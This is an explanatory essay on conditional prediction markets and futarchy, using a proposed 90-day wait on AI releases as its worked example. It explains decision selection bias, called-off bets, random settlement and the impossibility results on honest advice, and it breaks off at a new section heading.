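Suppose a government will decide by 1 July 2027 whether to adopt the 90-day wait, and people want to know how likely a serious AI incident is by the end of 2028 in each case. A bank offers two contracts, one that pays $1 if the government adopts the wait by the deadline and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Hanson (2000) points out in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* that a bank can sell such a pair for $1 without risk, because exactly one of the two will pay.

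People can then trade the contracts separately. If "adopted" sells for 40 cents, "not adopted" should sell for about 60. If the two together cost less than $1, a trader could buy both and make a guaranteed profit. If they cost more, a trader could buy pairs from the bank and sell the two contracts separately.

The bank can split each contract again, depending on whether an incident happens. Anyone holding "adopted" can exchange it for "incident and adopted" plus "no incident and adopted", since one of those will pay $1 whenever "adopted" would have. With invented prices, the four contracts might look like this:

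| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait adopted | $0.04 | $0.36 | $0.40 |
| Wait not adopted | $0.12 | $0.48 | $0.60 |
| Total | $0.16 | $0.84 | $1.00 |

Dividing the price of a joint event by the price of the option gives a conditional probability:

P(incident | adopted) = 0.04 / 0.40 = 10%

P(incident | not adopted) = 0.12 / 0.60 = 20%

So traders think an incident is half as likely if the government adopts the wait. An ordinary prediction market on incidents would show only the overall figure of 16%. As with any conditional forecast, the gap between 10% and 20% may not be an effect of the wait. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, discusses this problem.

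Ordinary markets sometimes happen to reveal conditional probabilities. In July 2026, after a new scandal, the market's probability that Graham Platner would drop out of the Democratic primary in Maine rose from 9% to 96%, and the Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) divides the 9-point rise by the 87-point rise and concludes that Platner was lowering the party's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. The same figures imply a 53% chance of winning with Platner and 63% without him. But the calculation assumes that the scandal didn't otherwise change the party's chances. It was also possible only because one price moved so far in a day, whereas a decision market could have shown both probabilities all along.

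### Bets with a refund

Called-off bets, as Hanson names them, are a simpler way to trade on the same probabilities. A trader pays 10 cents for a contract that pays $1 if there is an incident. If the government doesn't adopt the wait, the organiser cancels the bet and refunds the 10 cents. A second market works the same way, except that the organiser gives refunds if the government does adopt the wait.

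Anyone can build such a bet from the bank's contracts. The bettor gives the bank 10 cents for a tenth of an "adopted" contract and a tenth of a "not adopted" contract, then swaps the tenth of "adopted", which is worth 4 cents, for one "incident and adopted" contract, which also costs 4 cents. If the government rejects the wait, the tenth of "not adopted" pays 10 cents, which refunds the bet. If the government adopts the wait, the "incident and adopted" contract pays $1 if there is an incident and nothing if there isn't.

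Because of the refund, traders can decide whether to buy without knowing how likely the government is to adopt the wait. Someone who believes that the risk with the wait is 15% expects to gain 5 cents on a 10-cent contract if the government adopts the wait, and nothing otherwise. Buying is therefore worthwhile even if adoption is unlikely, but the expected gain falls from 2 cents when the chance of adoption is 40% to 0.05 cents when it is 1%. Hanson admits that trading costs could leave people with too little reason to bet on unlikely proposals.

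### From policy markets to futarchy

Hanson first posted the idea in April 1996 in *Policy Markets*, using the example of whether the United States would be more likely to go to war if voters re-elected Bill Clinton. Overcoming Bias' *My Best Idea* (2026) says it combines two older ideas, that speculative markets are good at gathering information and that information is valuable mainly when it helps with a particular decision. According to Overcoming Bias, a 1999 article, "Decision Markets," explained how conditional prices could advise decisions more generally. In a talk of the same name, Hanson (1999) suggested comparing crime rates with and without gun control, and listed school vouchers and the choice of an advertising agency among the decisions that markets could inform.

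Futarchy applies decision markets to a whole government. Its slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters elect representatives who define national welfare and oversee its measurement, and traders estimate which policies would increase welfare. Hanson's *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, says the resulting government could be anything from extreme socialism to a minimal state, depending on what voters want and what traders think would achieve it.

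Hanson calls the welfare measure GDP+. A simple version would average the square root of national income over all future years, giving each year a few per cent less weight than the year before. The square root makes each extra dollar count for less as a country gets richer. Other versions would add up separate figures for different groups of people, or include lifespan, leisure, the environment and happiness.

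A contract can also pay in proportion to a measure such as national welfare, W, which officials might score between 0 and 1. Suppose a contract that pays $W if the wait is adopted sells for 26 cents, and one that pays $1 if it is adopted sells for 40 cents. Traders then expect welfare of 0.26 / 0.40 = 0.65 with the wait. A contract that pays $1 if the wait is not adopted should sell for 60 cents. If one that pays $W in that case sells for 36 cents, traders expect welfare of 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60 without the wait. Under futarchy, the wait would then become law, provided the difference was clear enough.

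Hanson suggests that a difference might count as clear if it is at least twice the bid-ask spread in both markets, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. The spread is the gap between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller will take. The difference of 0.05 would be enough with spreads of 0.02, but not with spreads of 0.03. Another market could veto the policy if traders expected it to reduce welfare under the definition representatives will use a year later. This lets people bet that the current definition contains a mistake that representatives will soon correct.

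### Markets that advise and markets that decide

A decision market can be advisory or binding. In an advisory market, the government sees an estimated risk of an incident of 10% with the wait and 20% without it, then weighs this against its other concerns. In a binding market, the prices determine the choice by a rule fixed in advance. Futarchy is binding, and so is the governance that MetaDAO runs for startups. According to *where are all the decision markets*, MetaDAO's measure of success is the price of a startup's token.

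Hanson also describes binding markets for smaller decisions. A central bank could run three markets each week, on the results of raising interest rates, lowering them and leaving them unchanged. The bank would raise or lower rates if the market for that change was consistently priced higher than the market for no change.

A binding market needs a much better outcome measure than an advisory one, because nothing outside the measure can affect the choice. If the only contracts were on incidents, a binding market would favour any rule that reduced incidents, including a ban on AI. In an advisory market, an adviser or official could object that a ban has other drawbacks, but officials could also ignore prices they dislike. The choice between the two kinds also affects how well prices reflect causal effects and whether traders have a reason to misreport their beliefs.

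### The case for betting on decisions

Hanson thinks policy debate suffers because pundits lose little when they are wrong about a policy. Traders in a decision market risk money and can profit by correcting a mistaken price, so it is fair to ask critics of the price to trade on their view.

A market is also open to people nobody would appoint to a panel. Reciprocal scoring penalised the forecaster who foresaw that developers would evade the 90-day wait, because she put the risk of an accident at 40% and the others put it at about 20%. In a decision market, she could buy the contract on an accident, conditional on the wait, for 20 cents. If her estimate is right, she gains an average of 20 cents per contract when the government adopts the wait. An employee who knew of a plan to evade the rule could buy the same contract anonymously, without persuading a committee.

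The market then gives the government a probability for each option and updates it as traders learn more, but the price doesn't show why traders believe what they do.

Hanson's evidence is mostly about ordinary prediction markets. These markets came closer than major national polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and were more accurate than Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. Most traders in one set of election markets were biased towards their own candidate. But the traders who made the offers that others accepted were much less biased, invested twice as much and made a sixth as many errors, so they had more influence on the price.

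Elections and printer sales have definite results within months, and these tests did not require anyone to compare policies. The Iowa Electronic Markets came closer to such a comparison in 1996. People could combine their prices to estimate how each possible Republican nominee would do against Clinton, and traders always expected at least one other candidate to win more votes than Bob Dole would. The Republicans nominated Dole, so nobody could check the forecasts for the others. Hanson also acknowledged that no study had directly compared speculative markets with academic-style institutions, which a government would otherwise consult about a policy like the wait.

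### Should the chief executive go?

Hanson's favourite test is whether a company's shares would be worth more under a different chief executive. His *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down*, also from 1996, proposes a separate market in each company's shares, with trades cancelled if the chief executive doesn't step down within a year. If the price in that market is consistently and significantly higher than the ordinary share price, shareholders have a reason to want a new chief executive.

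Suppose that a company's shares trade at $108 on condition that the chief executive leaves and $98 on condition that the chief executive stays. If traders see a 20% chance of departure, the ordinary price should be 0.2 × 108 + 0.8 × 98 = $100. Because the ordinary price includes the chance of departure, comparing $108 with $100 understates the $10 difference between the options. Hanson's later version compares the two conditional prices directly. In one scenario, a company's charter requires the board to remove the chief executive if, for 90% of the last week of a quarter, buyers in the "leaves" market offer more than sellers in the "stays" market ask.

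This is a good test because the decision is easy to verify and the share price responds quickly. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014), Hanson guesses that setting up such markets for the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, would cost about $1 million. Researchers could then check whether companies that acted on the markets' forecasts did better than those that didn't. The comparison would be suggestive at best, since boards willing to act on the forecasts might also run their companies better in other ways.

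*Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later*, by FutureSearch, reports that the markets "never got built" and tries AI forecasts instead. FutureSearch asked whether removing a chief executive would raise earnings per share three years later. The predicted differences were stable when it repeated the forecasts, but small relative to the uncertainty. Forecasts must be stable to be usable, but stable forecasts can still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

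### What the method needs

Somebody has to list the options and define them precisely. The contracts on the 90-day wait must specify whether a law counts as adoption if it sets a 60-day wait or exempts small updates. A market on a shorter wait needs its own contracts. Hanson would charge a fee to make a proposal official, perhaps $100,000, and pay back ten times that amount if the proposal is approved. Without a fee, everyone would have to monitor a huge number of proposals in case one threatened their interests.

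The outcome must be measurable, and the decision must affect it by more than the noise in the prices. A 90-day wait might matter a lot for AI incidents but make no visible difference to the price of a contract on national welfare. Some outcomes, such as human extinction caused by AI, can't be traded because nobody could collect on the bet, so market prices are always conditional on the market surviving to pay. Hanson suggests adding to the welfare measure an estimate of how close the world has come to destruction, but traders would then be predicting the judgement of whoever made the estimate.

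The contracts also need dates for the decision and the outcome. A distant outcome ties up traders' money. Suppose a 10-cent contract pays out in ten years and you believe the true probability is 12%. Your expected gain is 20%, but a bond paying 4% a year would earn you 48% over the same period, so you would buy the bond and leave the contract mispriced. Hanson's remedy, described on Overcoming Bias, is to bet assets that grow in value, such as shares in an index fund. You would pay a tenth of a share for the chance of receiving a whole one, and your stake would keep earning a return.

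Finally, the market needs enough traders, and informed people have little reason to trade only with each other. Robin Hanson notes in the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson* that today's big platforms earn most of their money from people trading for fun or to hedge risks. He would like the people who want an answer to pay for it by subsidising a market.

Hanson's *Conditional Markets* describes a way to do this, called a market scoring rule. The organiser pays traders by the same logarithmic formula as in the self-resolving markets described earlier, but uses the real outcome instead of the last forecast. The organiser also multiplies each payment by b, which sets the stakes. If b is $10,000 and the market starts at 50%, the organiser can lose at most $10,000 × ln 2, or $6,931. Running one market for each option costs no more, because the organiser cancels all bets on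 the option the government rejects.

The reward for a useful insight is much smaller. A trader who correctly raises the market's estimate of the risk under the wait from 10% to 15% expects to gain about $122 if the government adopts the wait, or $49 after allowing for the 40% chance that it does. Few people would spend weeks studying the question for that amount. To make the same correction worth $10,000, the organiser would have to risk about $1.4 million. A government could justify this for a major law, but not for hundreds of smaller decisions. Hanson's $1 million for the Fortune 500 comes to only $2,000 per company, and a commenter on Overcoming Bias doubted that a subsidy of about that size would produce enough trading.

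Hanson replies that a market with power over an important policy would not stay small. If AI companies bought contracts to make the wait look bad, other traders could profit by betting against them, and that opportunity would attract more traders. The argument works best when everyone knows that the companies are trying to move the price and have no special knowledge. But AI companies know things about their models that outsiders don't, so other traders couldn't easily tell an attempt at manipulation from a well-informed bet. Hanson accepts that manipulators will sometimes succeed then, but argues that traders will overestimate the strength of the manipulators' motives as often as they underestimate it. The errors would cancel out over many decisions, but a government may decide on the 90-day wait only once.

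## Do prices conditional on a choice show what the choice would cause?

A decision market can make a helpful law look harmful even if nobody tries to manipulate it. Suppose the market on the 90-day wait shows a 14% risk of a serious AI incident if the government adopts the wait and 8% if it doesn't. Traders could set those prices even if they all agreed that the wait would halve the risk.

### When adopting the wait is a bad sign

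The prices make sense if officials may know something that traders don't. Suppose there is a 25% chance that officials have secret evidence that current AI models are dangerous. If they have it, they will certainly adopt the wait. If they don't, they will adopt it 20% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Chance | Risk with the wait | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials have alarming evidence | 25% | 20% | 40% |
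| Officials have no such evidence | 75% | 4% | 8% |

The government then adopts the wait in 40% of cases, made up of 25% in which officials have the evidence and 15% in which they don't. The risk given adoption is

P(incident | wait) = (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.04) / 0.40 = 14%

If the government rejects the wait, traders can infer that officials have no alarming evidence, so the risk is 8%.

But someone choosing a policy needs to know what would happen if the government imposed the wait whatever officials had seen. Statisticians write this with a "do":

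P(incident | do(wait)) = 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 8%

P(incident | do(no wait)) = 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 16%

The market prices differ from these figures because of decision selection bias. Adopting the wait is evidence that the models are dangerous, and in this example that evidence raises the probability of an incident by more than the wait lowers it. The bias remains even though the decision comes before the incident, because dangerous models can lead to both a government adopting the wait in 2027 and an incident in 2028.

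Officials know which row of the table applies to them, and the wait halves the risk in either row. The prices would mislead people who lack the officials' evidence, such as legislators and voters.

Outside markets, a human or AI adviser asked for the risk "if the wait is in force" should also answer 14%. If they gave the causal answer, 8%, instead, their expected Brier score after adoption would be 0.0036 worse. Scoring conditional forecasts therefore slightly penalises advisers for giving the number that decision-makers need.

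The AI forecasting tool described in FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* has a separate mode for each question. One forecasts an outcome with and without a condition, and the other forecasts it under each option the user could choose. The guide says that if the two conditional forecasts are nearly identical, the condition "does not actually bear on the outcome". But matching forecasts don't establish that the condition has no causal effect. If officials adopted the wait only when the risk was 16%, and the wait halved it to 8%, the forecasts would match whenever the risk was also 8% in the cases where they rejected the wait.

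### An election that changes nothing

The gap can also appear when nobody has secret information. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagines a market on whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack on the United States more likely. In the example, everyone knows that the world is in one of seven equally likely states, and that in each state the choice of president does not affect whether North Korea attacks.

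| Kim Jong-un | Election winner | Number of states | States with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in power | Clinton | 2 | 1 |
| Stays in power | Bush | 2 | 1 |
| Loses power | Clinton | 1 | 0 |
| Loses power | Bush | 2 | 0 |

The election result does not affect the risk of an attack, which is 2/7. Clinton wins in three possible states of the world, one of which has an attack, and Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack. The conditional prices should therefore be 1/3 for Clinton and 1/4 for Bush, and a voter who relied on them would choose Bush for no good reason. The prices differ because Clinton's victory is more common in the states where Kim stays in power.

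One remedy is to run separate markets for each outcome of a possible confounding factor, then average their prices, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Kim has a 4/7 chance of staying in power. The risk with Clinton is 1/2 if he stays and zero if he loses power, so the correct causal estimate is 1/2 × 4/7 + 0 × 3/7 = 2/7. But ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations for each candidate, and people might disagree about which factors to include.

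For the 90-day wait, this remedy would also need a price for the risk when officials have alarming evidence but reject the wait. In the example, they never do that, so the organiser would refund every bet on that combination and traders would have no reason to price it carefully.

Anders_H thought a binding commitment would work better. If voters promised to elect whichever candidate the market favoured, Kim's fate could affect the election only through the prices.

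### Two coins

A binding market has a similar problem. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), describes a trader who thinks a price of 25% is too high in a market where bets go ahead only if the price stays above that level. If the trader is wrong, the price will probably stay up and they will lose money. If they are right, the price will probably fall and the organiser will refund their bet. Traders who think the price is too high therefore have little reason to bet, and the price drifts upwards.

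Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, later gave a starker example with two coins. Everyone knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Each coin has a market in contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. When the markets close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other one.

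Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for coin B if they expect to learn before the markets close whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and traders will collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser won't flip it, and traders will get their money back. A trader who pays 90 cents for coin B therefore has a 59% chance of gaining 10 cents and otherwise loses nothing.

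Bolton Bailey ran this market with play money on Manifold and promised to reveal coin B's nature 24 hours before trading closed. Coin B's price rose to 90%, according to the site's newsletter article *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Another user added derivative markets on both coins, but the gap remained.

The early prices were badly wrong as forecasts of what flipping each coin would cause. The final decision was still sound because traders knew the truth about coin B by then. Waiting for that information gives a 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 83.6% chance of heads, compared with 60% for choosing coin A immediately. The experiment shows that people shouldn't act on the early prices, but it doesn't show that a binding market would make the wrong choice.

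Dynomight therefore suggested a second version, in which the bias can last until the close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 the markets close immediately, on a 2 the organiser reveals coin B's nature, and on any other number nothing happens. The close and the revelation are equally likely to come first. If traders expect the organiser to flip coin B when the close comes first, its price should be

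P(heads | organiser flips B) = 0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 74%

That is well above coin A's 60%, so if the markets close before the revelation, the organiser will flip the worse coin. Here the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But if coin B had just a 45% chance of always landing heads, the same formula would give 62%, and the organiser could choose a 45% chance of heads over a 60% one.

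Manifold's newsletter compares such cases to gerrymandering, a real danger that careful design can limit. It says the two-coin example depends on known odds, a revelation before the market closes, and the market determining its own result. But the odds needn't be known, because traders only have to expect that somebody will learn more about one option, which is normal for policies. And under futarchy, the market is supposed to determine the result.

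### No payout formula solves it

The organiser might hope to fix the incentives by paying traders differently. Dynomight has proved that this can't work as long as cancelled bets get a refund. Suppose a trader pays x, the final price is y, and the outcome is z. The payout can be any formula f(x, y, z), except that the organiser cancels the market and returns x if y is below some threshold. The trader's expected payout is then

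P(cancelled) × x + P(goes ahead) × E[f(x, y, z) | goes ahead]

This expression doesn't depend on what the outcome would have been in the cancelled cases. For example, two traders might each see a 50% chance that the market for a coin will go ahead, and agree about everything that would happen if it does, including a 70% chance of heads. The first thinks that if the market is cancelled, the coin would have had a 30% chance of heads, and the second thinks 10%. Their overall probabilities of heads are therefore 50% and 40%, but every possible bet is worth the same to both of them, so no formula can lead each to bid their own overall probability.

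The theorem assumes that the trader is unsure whether the market will go ahead, and that the final price gives them information about the coin. Just before the close, the trader may have little doubt about whether the market will go ahead and little left to learn from the final price. The theorem is about whether traders report their beliefs accurately, but a government may only need to know which option is best. It also doesn't cover markets that the organiser cancels at random, because a random cancellation gives no information about the coin.

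### Buying the option into first place

A defender of binding markets can point out that the advantage of a refund disappears for whoever triggers the action. Suppose nobody will learn anything more about coin B, its price is 59 cents, and coin A's is 60. If a trader buys coin B just before the close until its price reaches 61 cents, the organiser will flip it, and the trader will have paid up to 61 cents for something worth 59. The trader can't treat coin B's lead as a sign that somebody has discovered it always lands heads, because they created the lead themselves.

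This objection holds for a trader who makes the decisive bid. It doesn't hold for the early prices in Bailey's market, because putting coin B ahead with days to go didn't cause anyone to flip it. In the version with daily draws, the risk of an early close keeps the price at 74 cents instead of almost $1, but 74 cents is still too high.

The objection also implies that the prices of losing options are unreliable. An option that will almost certainly lose can trade above its real value, because buyers get their money back unless somebody discovers that it is good. A binding market could therefore rank the best option first while greatly understating its lead. Dynomight accepts that a trader who knows they will be the last to bid has a reason to bid honestly, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last second.

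### Price, then information, then decision

In slides from 2002, Hanson listed decision selection bias among the problems of conditional markets. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, his reply to Dynomight, he agrees that both coin markets give badly biased prices. He argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information may then appear, and somebody makes the decision afterwards. He advises organisers to avoid this sequence.

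He would announce the time of a decision shortly beforehand, so that traders needn't fear officials will learn more before acting. He would also let people with access to officials' information trade. In the wait example, informed trading would move the prices towards 20% with the wait and 40% without it if officials had alarming evidence, and towards 4% and 8% if they had none. Traders would favour the wait in both cases.

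But the prices would then reveal the secret evidence, which a government might have good reason to protect. Officials may also want a particular decision and trade to get it. A game on Manifold was a small test of trading by an interested insider. Decision markets chose the traders' moves in a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors. Their opponent fixed each of his moves before the markets opened and could bet in them until 12 hours before they closed. The traders won 4–3, but random moves would have won the match half the time.

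If officials don't know when they will want to decide, Hanson would give them a third option of deciding later. Before each possible decision time, traders would price coin A, coin B and a delay. In Bailey's version, the prices should be about 60 cents, 59 cents and 84 cents, so the organiser would wait, learn what coin B was, and then choose correctly. A government that might delay could hold such markets before each scheduled vote, although each round would need enough traders to produce a useful price.

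In *Mantic Monday* (2026), Alexander suggests another way to deal with information that will become public before the decision. A second set of markets would forecast the conditional prices on the eve of an election. In his example, the country has a 25% chance of striking oil. Oil would add five percentage points to economic growth under either party, and growth is three points higher under the Democrats with or without oil. But oil would also raise the Republicans' chance of winning from 50% to 90%.

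| | Growth if Democrats win | Growth if Republicans win | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional markets today | 5.31% | 3.88% | 1.44 points |
| Forecast of prices on election eve | 6.25% | 3.25% | 3 points |

By election eve everyone will know whether the country has found oil, so prices then will show the three-point effect in either case, as will the average across the two cases. Alexander notes that the method doesn't help with factors that affect the vote but remain unknown to traders. If officials kept their evidence about AI secret, traders on the eve of the decision would still price the risks at 14% and 8%.

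A post on Overcoming Bias calls the bias rare overall, after comparing a worst case with many other patterns of possible results for a company that keeps or replaces its chief executive. But these patterns are hypothetical, so they don't show how often the bias would arise in real decisions. The post's more useful claim is that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. If that is right, a market whose prices alone determine the decision should avoid the bias.

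### The Bronze Bull

A more recent objection is that traders' beliefs can create the bias in a binding market, even without secret evidence or a trick coin. Suppose someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would slightly reduce national welfare, but traders think the market will approve such a luxury mainly when the economy is strong, so they expect welfare to be higher if the statue is approved.

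Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, welfare is 0.8 in good times and 0.3 in bad times, and the statue reduces welfare by 0.02. The market approves the statue 60% of the time in good times and 40% of the time in bad times. The probability of good times is then 60% if the statue is approved and 40% if it is rejected.

| | Statue | No statue |
|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare given the market's decision | 0.58 | 0.50 |
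| Expected welfare if somebody simply imposed the choice | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The market therefore appears to favour a harmful project. It could also reject a helpful bank rescue, because approving one would suggest that a crisis was coming. The 90-day wait is more like the rescue, because approving it would suggest that traders thought AI was dangerous.

The weak point is the assumption that the market approves the statue more often in good times. If the approval contract always traded at 0.58 and the rejection contract at 0.50, a binding market would approve the statue in good times and bad. Approval would then not depend on the economy, and the approval contract would be worth 0.53. Superstitious traders might keep the rejection contract at 0.50, since the organiser would always refund it. But a trader with enough money could buy rejection contracts until the price reached 0.54. The market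 would then reject the statue, and those contracts would be worth 0.55 on average. So when everyone has the same information about the economy, a trader can profit by correcting the mistake.

The argument is stronger when traders have different pieces of news about the economy and the market closes before its prices reflect all of them. The result then does reveal something that each trader didn't know. The size of the bias is

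(0.8 − 0.3) × [P(good times | approved) − P(good times | rejected)]

A difference of more than four percentage points in the brackets outweighs the statue's cost of 0.02. The difference would have to exceed 40 points to hide a policy effect of 0.2. The Bronze Bull is therefore a serious problem for policies that have a small effect on an outcome compared with other events. Most policies are like this when judged by national welfare, the measure futarchy would use.

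People who make proposals could also create the uncertainty deliberately. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 forum post, considers an organisation that approves spending if a market predicts it will raise the price of the organisation's token. Someone requests $600,000 for a marketing campaign before anyone knows whether a major exchange will take part. The exchange has a 20% chance of taking part, and the campaign is worth $1.2 million if it does and $100,000 if it doesn't. On average the proposal loses $280,000, but traders may price it as though the exchange will take part, because the market is most likely to approve it in that case.

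If the truth always came out before the decision, this would do no harm. The organisation would run the campaign only when it was worthwhile, and would gain $120,000 on average. The danger is greater when the decision depends on an average of prices over several days. If coin B traded at 75 cents for six days and fell to zero on the seventh, its average would be 64 cents, and the organiser would flip a coin that everyone knew would land tails. Traders who foresaw this would pay less for coin B, but the early prices could still affect the result. Averaging over two weeks, as Hanson has proposed for futarchy, makes brief manipulation harder but gives more weight to prices set before traders knew the facts. To reduce this bias, Overcoming Bias recommends a short period that everyone knows in advance.

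### Deciding by coin toss

Choosing at random removes the source of decision selection bias, as it does in an experiment. How well this works depends on which bets the organiser settles. Random choice can also give advisers a reason to be honest.

Suppose a coin toss makes the decision 5% of the time, the market makes it the rest of the time, and bets on the chosen option always count. In the Bronze Bull example, the chance of approval in good times would fall only from 60% to 59.5%, and the bias from 0.10 to 0.095, because the market would still make most of the decisions traders bet on.

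Overcoming Bias proposes a less disruptive scheme, randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. A commenter there asks whether traders would also need a market that counts only the random rejections, and the wait example suggests that they would. Random rejections would make up 2% of all cases and ordinary rejections 60%, so including the random ones would raise the price for "no wait" only from 8% to 8.6%. A separate market on the random rejections would show 28%, compared with a 14% risk when the government adopts the wait, so traders could see that the wait halves the risk in the cases where officials want it.

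*No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* goes further and proposes that the organiser cancel all bets 99.9% of the time, leaving officials free to use the prices as they like. ("EDT" is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for.) In the other 0.1% of cases, a random draw picks the option and the bets count. Traders can ignore how officials use the prices, because bets count only when the option is chosen at random. In the wait example, they would set the prices at 8% and 16%, the correct causal figures.

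The critic who proposed the Bronze Bull replies that acting on causal prices always corrupts them, because traders will account for how officials react. This is wrong for honest traders, because their refund is the same whatever officials decide. But a trader who wants a particular decision can now move the price at very little risk.

Suppose two firms are competing for a government contract. Officials give it to the firm with the better price 80% of the time, and bets count only in the 1% of cases where a coin toss decides. The worse firm buys enough contracts on itself to keep its price ahead. It wins the government contract in 0.99 × 0.80 = 79.2% of cases, and loses money on its bets only if the coin toss picks it, which happens 0.5% of the time. It breaks even if its loss in that case is

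0.792 / 0.005 = 158 times the contract's value

For a $10 million contract, the firm could afford to lose about $1.6 billion. This overstates the incentive a little, because the firm would win 20% of the time even with the worse price. Counting only the increase in its chance of winning from 20% to 80%, the firm could still afford to lose 119 times the contract's value, or about $1.2 billion.

The calculation also leaves out the traders who would bet against the firm, and their bets would rarely count either. If their money is tied up for a year and a bond pays 4%, a bet that counts 0.5% of the time must make a profit of $8 per dollar staked when it does count to match the bond on average, and few mispriced contracts offer that much.

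*No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* answers that the stakes can be raised to offset the small chance that a bet counts. An organiser who wanted to spend $10,000 on attracting traders could offer $10 million, payable only 0.1% of the time, and insure against having to pay it for slightly more than $10,000. Similarly, if a bet has a 0.5% chance of counting, a claim that pays $1 only if the bet counts should cost about half a cent. Traders could deposit these claims instead of cash, which would let them bet 200 times as much against the manipulator with the same money. This would restore the ordinary defence against manipulation, provided that somebody sold the claims and could be relied on to pay.

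Random settlement is easiest for an organisation that makes many similar decisions. An agency with 1,000 grant applications could run a market on each, choose one application at random to settle, and let people use the same money in all 1,000 markets. Random settlement is harder to use for a single national law. The expected harm from randomising would be small, because a 1% chance of a coin toss means a 0.5% chance of the wrong choice. If the wait cuts the risk of an incident from 16% to 8%, randomising adds only 0.04 percentage points to the risk. But the government would have to honour the result, even if that meant abandoning a law it thought would prevent a disaster. If traders doubted that it would, they would go back to guessing what officials knew. Companies might also obey a law less willingly if a coin toss had imposed it, so the price might not apply to a law adopted in the usual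 way.

### How far a government could trust the prices

The same beliefs about the 90-day wait can produce very different prices, depending on how officials decide and which bets count:

| Design | Risk with the wait | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide using secret evidence | 14% | 8% |
| Officials first publish alarming evidence | 20% | 40% |
| Officials first show that they have none | 4% | 8% |
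| A separate market covers random rejections | 14% | 28% |
| Bets count only when a coin toss decides | 8% | 16% |

Only the first design makes the wait look harmful, but it is the easiest to set up, because the government doesn't have to reveal or promise anything. Dynomight's criticism therefore applies fully to ordinary advisory markets and to conditional forecasts about what a government will do. Hanson's remedies should work when the time of the decision is announced, officials have no important secrets, and traders have had time to share what they know. A company choosing between two advertising agencies might meet these conditions, but a government deciding whether AI is dangerous probably wouldn't.

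A biased price can still be useful if people know the direction of the bias. The market in the previous section put the risk of an incident at 10% with the wait and 20% without it. If the main source of bias is that governments adopt the wait when they are alarmed, the prices make the wait look worse than it is, so a lower risk with the wait is fairly strong evidence that the wait reduces risk. But a government that adopts the wait may also regulate AI carefully in other ways, which would make the wait look better than it is. The organiser could help settle which bias is larger by adding a market on whether the government will pass other AI safety laws, with and without the wait.

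## Can an adviser be paid to be honest about options that are not chosen?

Decision selection bias can make a price misleading even when every trader is honest. A separate problem with conditional forecasts is that an adviser who knows exactly what each option would cause may get a better score by lying.

Suppose a government wants AI developers to fix a serious flaw in their models by the end of 2028. An adviser believes this has a 55% chance of happening if the government imposes the 90-day wait and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The government asks for both probabilities and picks the option with the higher one. It then pays the adviser according to the Brier score of the forecast for that option, which is the only one it can check. (These numbers are invented.)

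If the adviser is honest, the government imposes the wait, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. If the adviser gives the wait a 0% chance, the government rejects it. Only the honest 5% forecast then counts, and the expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Lower is better, so the adviser scores better by lying. Nobody can catch the lie, because nobody will see what the wait would have done.

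The lie works because the adviser can steer the government from an uncertain success to a nearly certain failure, which reduces the part of the Brier score that reflects how uncertain the event is.

### Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result

In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that switching to another standard scoring rule won't help. Their result, as Hudson explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), applies when there is one adviser, the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, and the scoring rule is symmetric, meaning that it ignores which outcome the decision-maker wants. Under these conditions, no rule can both ensure that the decision-maker chooses the best option and give the adviser a positive reason to be honest about it.

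A symmetric scoring rule gives an honest forecaster the same expected score for an event with a 5% chance as for one with a 95% chance. If the rule is also strictly proper, the expected score improves as the chance moves away from 50% in either direction. Under any such rule, the adviser would therefore rather have the government choose the 5% option than the 55% one.

Hanson's decision markets have a similar weakness. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) imagine a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader before the close agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects only the forecast for solar, the company picks wind, and the trader earns nothing because they left the forecast for wind unchanged.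 If they also lower the forecast for wind to zero, the company picks solar, which the trader considers the worse option, and the trader can expect a reward for correcting solar's forecast. A trader who tried this earlier would risk someone else correcting the forecast for wind.

### Giving every option a chance

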